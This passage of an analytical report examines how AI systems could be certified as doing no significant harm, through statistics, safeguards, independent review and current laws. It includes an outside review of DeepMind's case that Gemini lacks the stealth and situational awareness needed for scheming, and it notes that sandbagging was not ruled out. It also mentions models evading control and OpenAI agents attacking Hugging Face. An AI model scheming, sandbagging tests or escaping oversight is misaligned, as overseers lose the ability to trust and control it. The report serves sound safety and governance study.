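Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using easier substitutes for "harm" in particular settings, which again raises the problem of what the substitute leaves out.

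Dickson objects that mathematical proofs concern systems of symbols rather than the physical world. For example, NASA's engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander to fail. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, and the proof did not cover the other 80%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world, and he would rather its supporters worked directly on identifying the threats.

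*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. If the temperature does stay below that limit, a proof based on it is sound. A monitor can also watch the running system and switch to a simpler backup when events don't match the model.

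This answer works well for temperatures and refund caps but helps much less with manipulation. A cautious model of how customers react would have to assume that almost any sentence could mislead someone, so an agent held to that model could say almost nothing.

### What has been achieved since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal and now directs the programme, says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for writing and checking proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025)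 names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration.

That is a much smaller target than safe AI in general, but it has a precedent. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter with people aboard. The effort of writing such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of this work.

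*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on agents built on language models and found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task. The main bottleneck is writing the specification. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a verifier can correctly prove that a plan satisfies the mistranslated rule, but the proof doesn't show that the plan satisfies the intended one.

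Checking each action separately doesn't solve the problem either. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These figures could change substantially, since Dantas and colleagues rate seven of the field's nine main findings as having very low certainty. Their review is a preprint, and a single reviewer selected the studies.

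### Claims that can be verified

Proof has succeeded only for narrow claims. Supporters of the approach mention a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is much easier to specify than one that can't make anything harmful. A certificate can be similarly narrow if it names its five dimensions and states that it covers no others. The firm then knows which tests to run, and a customer who worries about dependence can see that nobody tested for it.

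The certificate also has to specify the configuration it covers. As Ammann notes about proofs, someone who didn't do the verification needs good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question. The retailer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model, prompt, tool permissions and server code, so that anyone with access could check that the agent in use is the one the firm tested.

Stating a confidence level replaces "does no harm" with a claim that the test results can support. For over-limit refunds, a proof could replace the sampled evidence, because the server's refund cap is ordinary software, provided that the agent has no other way to move money. The other dimensions would still need trials.

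The last element is an end date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that systems with proofs also have one, after which they would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone verified them again. A shorter period makes the claim easier to support because customers, attackers and the retailer's own policies have less time to change.

With all four elements, the retailer's certificate might read:

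> The support agent with the attached fingerprint met its limits for privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, harmful replies to users in crisis, discriminatory treatment and manipulation. An agent that exceeds any of these limits would pass the tests at most 5% of the time, provided that real chats resemble the English-language test chats. This certificate covers no other harms. It expires after six months, or as soon as the configuration changes.

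## How strong, independent and recent the evidence must be

The retailer's certificate allows a 5% risk of error, lasts six months and comes from a testing firm that the retailer pays. A sceptical customer might want a lower risk of error, a certificate that expires sooner or a more independent tester. But first the customer and the retailer have to agree on who must prove what.

### The burden of proof

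Suppose a retailer's support agent leaks personal data in 5 of 500 test conversations, against a limit of 1%. The lower and upper bounds on its leak rate are 0.4% and 2.1%, so the result is unresolved because the limit lies between them. There is no certificate if the retailer has to prove that the agent is safe, but the certificate stands if an objector has to prove that the agent is harmful.

The retailer should bear the burden of proof, because it makes the claim, profits from the agent and controls the chat logs that an outsider would need to prove harm. But no retailer can rule out every imaginable harm, and a rival could delay a good product indefinitely by thinking of new ones.

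Safety engineers use *defeaters* to divide the work between an objector and the party making the claim. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine an argument if it were right. For example, an objector might point out that nobody has checked whether the AI judge notices a leaked phone number when the agent spells it out in words. The retailer then has to test for such leaks or narrow its claim, even if the objector hasn't shown that they happen. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies a method called Assurance 2.0, under which an argument is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Someone other than the retailer should probably decide which doubts are credible.

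### How sure to be

A certifier can make two kinds of mistake, and their costs determine how much confidence it needs.

| | The agent is within its limit | The agent exceeds its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the certificate | No loss | H, the harm to people who relied on the certificate |
| Withhold the certificate | D, the cost of delay, including help that users go without | No loss |

Let q be the probability that the agent is within its limit. Issuing the certificate then costs (1 − q)H on average, and withholding it costs qD. Issuing is the better choice when

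q > H / (H + D)

If a false certificate does 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, the probability q has to be above 95%. For replies to users in crisis, suppose a needless delay costs $10,000 and an agent above the limit would do $10 million of harm before anyone noticed. Then q has to be above 99.9%.

Raising the required confidence takes less extra testing than tightening the harm limit by the same factor. If the evaluator starts out treating every harm rate as equally likely, about 3,000 clean crisis conversations make it 95% likely that the rate is within the 0.1% limit, and about 6,900 make it 99.9% likely. Cutting the doubt fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, therefore requires 2.3 times as many conversations, while a limit 50 times stricter would require 50 times as many.

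But more conversations help only if the test is sound. If the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the test conversations are nothing like how real people in crisis write, no number of them can raise q to 99.9%. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as a comparison with real chats.

The formula needs only the ratio of H to D, so a certifier does not have to put a price on a suicide, which many people will object to doing. Srivastava does not convert harms such as lost dignity into money, and some prohibitions in *R-BED* can't be traded for business benefits at all. But a certifier who refuses to name even a ratio still implies one by choosing a confidence level. For example, a certifier who requires q to be 95% for every dimension treats a false certificate for crisis replies as no worse than one for misdirected refunds.

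Engineers in other industries often use categories instead of a formula. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers rate a possible failure by how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it and whether anyone could still control the situation. According to the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, a system that rates badly on all three would face the strictest requirements, including numerical risk targets, several kinds of evidence and an independent assessment.

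### Safeguards and rare harms

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reviewed 112 studies and found that many argue a system is "no worse" than a baseline without setting a numerical threshold or showing that the baseline is safe. Many also don't report how independent, complete or recent their evidence is. At most 10% connect their safety claims to monitoring after release.

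Testers have to choose the limit before the test. Otherwise, a tester who saw 5 leaks in 500 conversations could set the limit at 2.5%, and the agent would pass.

The same caution applies to safeguards, which Srivastava grades by level. At L0 the safeguard exists, and at L1 someone has reviewed its design. At L2 it has been tested with realistic failures and has met targets set in advance, and at L3 an independent party has verified that evidence. A safeguard against a high-consequence harm counts only if it reaches at least L2.

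In an invented example from Srivastava's *R-BED*, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The raw figures suggest that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the safeguard (6.8%) by the lower bound without it (16.6%), which supports a reduction of only 59%.

A second safeguard may help less than expected if it shares a weakness with the first. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both will fail together 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but could do so as often as 10% of the time if they share a weakness. A certifier should assume 10% unless someone has shown that the failures are independent.

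For the most severe harms, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. According to a review of DeepMind's safety case, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second. Engineers therefore combine tests with mathematical analysis, design reviews, operating experience and checks on how the developer works.

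### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | An upper bound on the failure rate for requests like those in the test | Little information about other requests or very rare harms |
| Red-teaming | Proof that a failure is possible, or some evidence of resistance if a skilled team fails | No failure rate for ordinary use |
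| Controlled trials | An estimate of how much harm the system adds | High cost, and wide intervals when the trial is small |
| Incident records | Proof that a harm occurs in real use, and a minimum for how often | Unreported cases, and no record for a new system |
| Expert judgement | A reasoned estimate where data are lacking, and ideas about what could go wrong | Errors that experts share and others can't easily check |

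Incident records can indicate a minimum number of harms but not, on their own, a maximum. If three customers report leaks in 100,000 chats, at least three leaks probably happened. If only one victim in ten complains, there were about 30. That would still be far below the 1% limit, but the retailer would have to justify the figure of one in ten, and victims who never learn of a leak can't report it.

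Comparisons can also measure something other than the harm at issue. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between the AI and the human reviewer was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two humans. This is decent evidence that the AI was about as consistent as a second human reviewer, but not that the scores were right or fair, because two reviewers can make the same mistake. The 5% acceptance threshold was also generous, because as a limit on added inconsistency it would have let the rate rise from 3% to 8%.

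Evidence about severe harms should come from sources with different weaknesses. For crisis replies, the retailer could combine a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a review of transcripts by clinicians. Three benchmarks written from the same template would add much less.

### Who produced the evidence

Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence:

| Level | Who produces the evidence | Example for the retailer |
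|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system | The chatbot team |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | Another team under the same director |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal audit |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A testing firm that loses nothing if the agent fails |

The condition for I3 is strict. A firm that the retailer pays may not meet it, even if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail, because a firm that gives clients failing results may lose their future business. The company behind AIUC-1 would also struggle to meet it, since it sells insurance along with its certificates.

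Independence doesn't make evidence correct, as Srivastava acknowledges. The chatbot team knows the agent's weak points better than any outsider, and an outside firm with little access may miss them. Independent testers probably find failures that self-assessment misses, but *R-BED* lists this as one of seven hypotheses that nobody has yet tested. The whole scheme is unvalidated, although Srivastava has checked that software follows some of its rules. That check would count as I0 on the scheme's own scale.

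Buyers can't judge whether testing was independent unless they know who did it. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports on a letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lawmakers complained that the model's safety documentation lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments.

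### When evidence expires

Under the retailer's certificate, any change to the configuration ends the certification, so correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would be enough. Srivastava proposes a more proportionate rule, the *Evidence Validity Register*. For each test result, the register lists the exact model, prompt, tools and other components at the time of the test, along with a review date. It also states how strongly the result depends on each component. When a component changes, the default consequences are as follows:

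| How much the result depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. A result marked for retesting can support the current authorisation until a set deadline, but can't justify giving the agent more authority. An invalid result no longer counts, and the claim becomes unresolved again.

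Suppose the retailer switches to a major new version of its model. The results for privacy, crisis replies, discrimination and manipulation depend critically on the model, so they become invalid. The tests of the server's refund cap may need only a review, because the cap works whatever the model produces.

This would save a lot of needless testing, but the register depends on honest labels. A retailer could call a large change a patch or describe a critical component as peripheral. Srivastava also warns that the register doesn't account for small changes adding up, so twenty patches could produce a very different prompt without triggering a retest. For dimensions that depend on what the agent writes, a certifier could require a short fixed test after every prompt change.

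Evidence also goes out of date when the system stays the same, because customers and attackers change. By default, *R-BED* limits an authorisation to between 90 and 365 days, depending on the severity of the harm, the strength of the safeguards and how quickly staff would notice a problem. A dangerous reply to a suicidal customer can do harm before anyone reads the chat, which would put the retailer's agent in the strictest tier and limit its certificate to 90 days, about half of the planned six months. Srivastava chose these defaults as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

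Lee, Zhu and colleagues' standard argument for updated systems relies partly on the new version showing "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the old one. A small enough test would nearly always support this claim. The baseline also changes with each version. Ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points to the leak rate would add two points, twice the retailer's limit. The certifier should therefore test every new version against the original limit.

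### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case organises all this evidence into claims, the evidence for each claim, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports it. For systems with several limits, Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose the *threshold-comparator pattern*. The main claim is that the system meets thresholds T_1 to T_n in a stated context. The developer then has to supply four things:

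- a breakdown of the main claim into measurable quantities, each with its threshold
- a rule for combining the results, fixed in advance, that takes account of uncertainty and correlation
- a justification for the thresholds and for which takes priority when they conflict
- the test data, acceptance criteria and summaries of independent reviews.

The retailer would have one subclaim for each of its five dimensions. For privacy, the subclaim is that the agent leaks data in at most 1% of English-language chats. The evidence is 1,000 clean conversations and a check of the AI judge against 50 known failures. The argument is that the upper bound on the leak rate, corrected for the judge's mistakes, is 0.56%, as long as the test chats resemble real ones. That condition, which an ordinary table of test results could easily leave out, becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, such as a comparison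 with chats from the pilot.

The pattern does not specify a combining rule, so even a weighted average would fit it. But a certificate of no significant harm must require the system to pass on every dimension.

An example elsewhere in the same preprint shows why it matters that the pattern accounts for uncertainty. A system counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If that score came from 18 failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 25.5%, which is above the threshold, so the claim would be unresolved.

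### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

According to DeepMind's safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both *stealth* at the level of the most capable humans and basic *situational awareness*, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. The evidence that the model lacks these abilities comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

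*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. The paper's seven authors come mostly from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, with links to City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the standard the review uses to judge DeepMind's case.

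The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system in use, looked for ways it could cause harm and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases to show that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The reviewers found problems with the claim itself. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether it had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind's tests mainly cover one of them, the language model.

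The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth. Both were accidents rather than scheming, and the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but they still count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

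If a model really needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. But the reviewers want DeepMind to show that it lacks both, because a model might manage with one. For example, a model without situational awareness could find the information it needs in its instructions. Requiring both also reduces the risk of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose a model has both abilities, and the tests for each have an independent 5% chance of missing it. The chance of wrongly clearing the model is 9.75% if only one ability has to appear missing, and 0.25% if both do.

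The tests provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They consider two of the five stealth tests useful, and two others weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. They conclude that the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks the abilities as tested, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in use. DeepMind also did not rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

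The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a release decision, so some of their criticism may be harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. They also praise the case as unusually explicit about its reasoning and weaknesses, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, and the company does not appear to have replied elsewhere.

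The review also took a long time relative to how long the evidence was expected to stay valid. DeepMind expected its 2025 safety case to cover immediate successors for four months, and that may have been optimistic, because developers are trying to improve abilities, such as planning, that make a model better at scheming. The review took three months and appeared in April 2026. To inform a release decision, reviewers would have to start while the developer was still building the model.

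## What laws and developers require today

None of the main schemes governments and AI developers had adopted by October 2026 certifies that a system does no significant harm across several dimensions. Some come close in one respect. The EU's AI Act exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to determine that every systemic risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic make a separate decision about each of a few severe dangers before releasing a model. But none of them combines a broad list of harms with numerical limits and an outside check that the system meets those limits.

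| Scheme | Harm dimensions | Must all pass? | When evidence is missing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, exemption for listed uses | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, but without numerical limits | The high-risk rules apply unless the provider can justify the exemption | The provider; authorities can request its assessment |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, for each hazard and overall | A new system can't lawfully go on sale; an older, unchanged one can stay | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and products |
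| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four named systemic risks and any others the developer identifies | Yes, for each risk and overall | The developer allows for uncertainty with a safety margin | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office supervises |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks from weapons, unsupervised crime and loss of control | No pass mark | Release can go ahead; the auditor reports departures from the rules | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 |
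| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None fixed | No system has to pass | No consequence, because SB 813 requires no audit | Auditors that the state designates or registers |
| US pre-release review (voluntary) | National security risks | Not public | Not public | The federal government |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | None reported | None reported | An outside auditor and a board committee |
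| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes; each needs low capability or adequate safeguards | OpenAI has treated the threshold as reached | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, among others | A separate decision on each | Anthropic has treated a threshold as reached | Anthropic |

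### The EU exemption

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring people's credit. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A significant risk to any one of the three rules out the exception, so the wording resembles a conjunctive test, in which a system must pass on every dimension.

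In practice, the provider doesn't have to measure any harm. The exemption applies if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review
- it prepares material for an assessment.

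Recital 53's examples include sorting incoming documents into categories and polishing the language of a draft. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

All four conditions concern the system's influence on a decision. A system with little influence usually does little harm, but not always. Suppose a program sorts job applications into complete and incomplete, and wrongly marks 3% of those with foreign diplomas as incomplete. The task is narrow and procedural, yet some good applicants never reach a recruiter. The provider could discover this with a few hundred test applications, but none of the conditions requires such a test.

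The provider does have to document its assessment before the system goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps this duty and lets national authorities request the assessment. Providers must still register exempt systems in an EU database, but with less information than before. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the register but objects that the shorter entries will make these systems hard to track across countries. The objection is a good one, because the full assessment goes only to authorities that ask for it, so a job applicant who suspects a problem has little more than the public entry.

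The exemption and the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The retailer's support agent needs neither the exemption nor a conformity assessment, because answering a shop's customers isn't a listed use.

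### Conformity assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. It has to meet separate requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider also has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand.

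This is close to the structure of a certificate of no significant harm, except that the AI Act doesn't supply the thresholds. One maker of hiring software might accept a two-point gap between men and women in wrongful rejections, another might accept a ten-point gap, and both might declare that their systems conform. European standards could limit that choice, but they are late.

Most providers of listed systems will also assess themselves. The European Union notes in the Omnibus that biometric systems are currently the only listed ones that outside assessment bodies may have to examine. AI in a regulated product doesn't automatically need an outside assessor either, because some product laws let manufacturers rely on standards instead. A certificate that an outside body issues for a listed system can last up to four years under Article 44 of the AI Act. Srivastava's default maximum for an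 authorisation is 365 days.

Systems already on the market can avoid the assessment for longer. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system first sold a week before the cut-off could therefore stay on sale for years without an assessment, while a rival's identical system, with the same evidence missing, would need one if it went on sale a week later.

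The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can't offset a breach with good results elsewhere. A system with another purpose is also banned if users can foreseeably and reproducibly obtain such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider without test results would probably struggle to demonstrate this, but the law sets no numerical threshold for a sufficient reduction.

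### The Code's rule for accepting risk

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The Code's rule for accepting risk is closer to a conjunctive test than that of any other public scheme. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, or other suitable criteria. It then applies them with a safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If any of these is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.

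The check on overall risk goes beyond a conjunctive test, which only requires each risk to be acceptable on its own. If a developer accepted a 1% chance of disaster each year from each of the Code's four named risks, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9% a year. A developer could reasonably accept each risk but not the total.

The safety margin has to allow for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. The Code also requires developers to evaluate their models for the risks they identify, so a developer that had never tested for harmful manipulation couldn't make up for the missing evaluation with a safety margin alone.

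The developer chooses the criteria and makes the decision. It must normally involve independent evaluators, though the Code allows exceptions. It reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Union notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on a code that has been found adequate. Developers that sign the Code agree to follow a procedure, but they do not receive a certificate by signing.

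### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Skadden, 2026). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement starts a year later.

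The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk on the same scale of casualties and damage as the California and New York laws, and the harm has to arise in one of three ways:

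- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, not whether a model stays within a limit on any of these. The act's requirements include following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards if a model triples a novice's chance of making a weapon, and tests show that its model doubles it. An auditor could report full compliance, even though a rival that had set its threshold at 1.5 times would have had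 to act on the same result.

A missing evaluation doesn't block a release under these provisions. The developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it could validly disclose that none did. If the developer promised a test in its framework and never ran it, the auditor would have to describe any material deviation. There might be no deviation to describe if the framework never mentioned the test, so a developer can reduce its risk of a bad audit by promising less.

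The act has stricter rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor also gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor could still fall short of Srivastava's strictest level of independence, since it may hope the developer will hire it again the next year.

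### What the frameworks promise

An audit against a framework can only be as demanding as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

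They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Such a company would score 54% overall, three times the median. That total matches the plain average of the last column, so a good governance score partly offsets the 39% for the part that includes setting limits on risk.

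All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which are the harms most likely to be missing from a list.

Stelling and colleagues add that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development. Such promises are hard to break, so an auditor would have difficulty finding a breach. California's SB-53 has the same problem. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

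The scores cover what companies wrote down in 2025, which may differ from what they do. A careful company that wrote very little could score below a careless one that copied every best practice into its framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on this study. A field this young was also likely to score badly against the standards of nuclear power. Even so, the finding on risk tolerance agrees with Anterola and colleagues, who found that companies set thresholds ad hoc.

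### California regulates the auditors

California considered a scheme much closer to a certificate of no significant harm. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft of the bill under which private organisations would have certified AI models and applications. Each organisation would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape. The organisation would have had to decertify any system that didn't meet its requirements.

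In lawsuits over injury or property damage, the draft would also have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The presumption might have applied even if the certifier had never tested for the harm in question.

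According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, a later version would have had a state commission set two levels of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that went substantially further, but neither level survived. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and the state doesn't endorse any system. In a lawsuit over harm, an auditor's compliance with one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That seems wiser than the original presumption, given how little work has gone into validating the tests that a certificate would rest on.

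CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a companion law on who may sell audits. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept work where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. At the end, the auditor signs a statement confirming only that the audit followed the law, so a buyer can't read it as a finding that the system is safe.

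An investigator's independence may be hard to judge when the developer supplies the resources for the investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates but lists freedom from "operational or management dependence" among the criteria. The agency will have to decide whether free access to the developer's own models counts as dependence. If it does, some of the most capable investigators could be excluded, because outsiders often can't study a model without the developer's help.

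### Voluntary federal schemes

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to publish the framework. As long as it remains confidential, the retailer would learn almost nothing from being told that the government had reviewed a model, because a buyer can't know which risks the government examined, what result would have caused concern or how the framework treats a test that the developer didn't run.

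On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Like a management-system certificate, it concerns how companies run themselves rather than how much harm their systems do.

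### One decision for each danger

Developers come closer to a conjunctive test when they decide whether to release a model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. The rule for release amounts to:

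for every danger j: capability_j is below High, or safeguards_j are adequate

The words "for every" mean that the developer must qualify on each danger, so strong safeguards against biological misuse can't compensate for weak ones against cyberattacks. The "or" means that the developer can qualify on each danger by showing either that the model lacks the ability or that people won't be able to misuse it.

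The second route is useful when the evidence doesn't settle what a system can do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High. It treated the system as High anyway and applied the matching safeguards. It did the same for the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them.

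Assuming the worst is a sensible way to handle missing or inconclusive evidence about a dangerous ability. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that even 153 participants may be too few to rule out a doubling of a novice's success, and a developer that takes this precaution doesn't have to wait for a larger trial. But safety then depends on the safeguards, and a certifier would still need test results showing whether they work. The precaution also makes the label less informative, because a model rated High may have the dangerous ability or may be one that the developer couldn't show to lack it.

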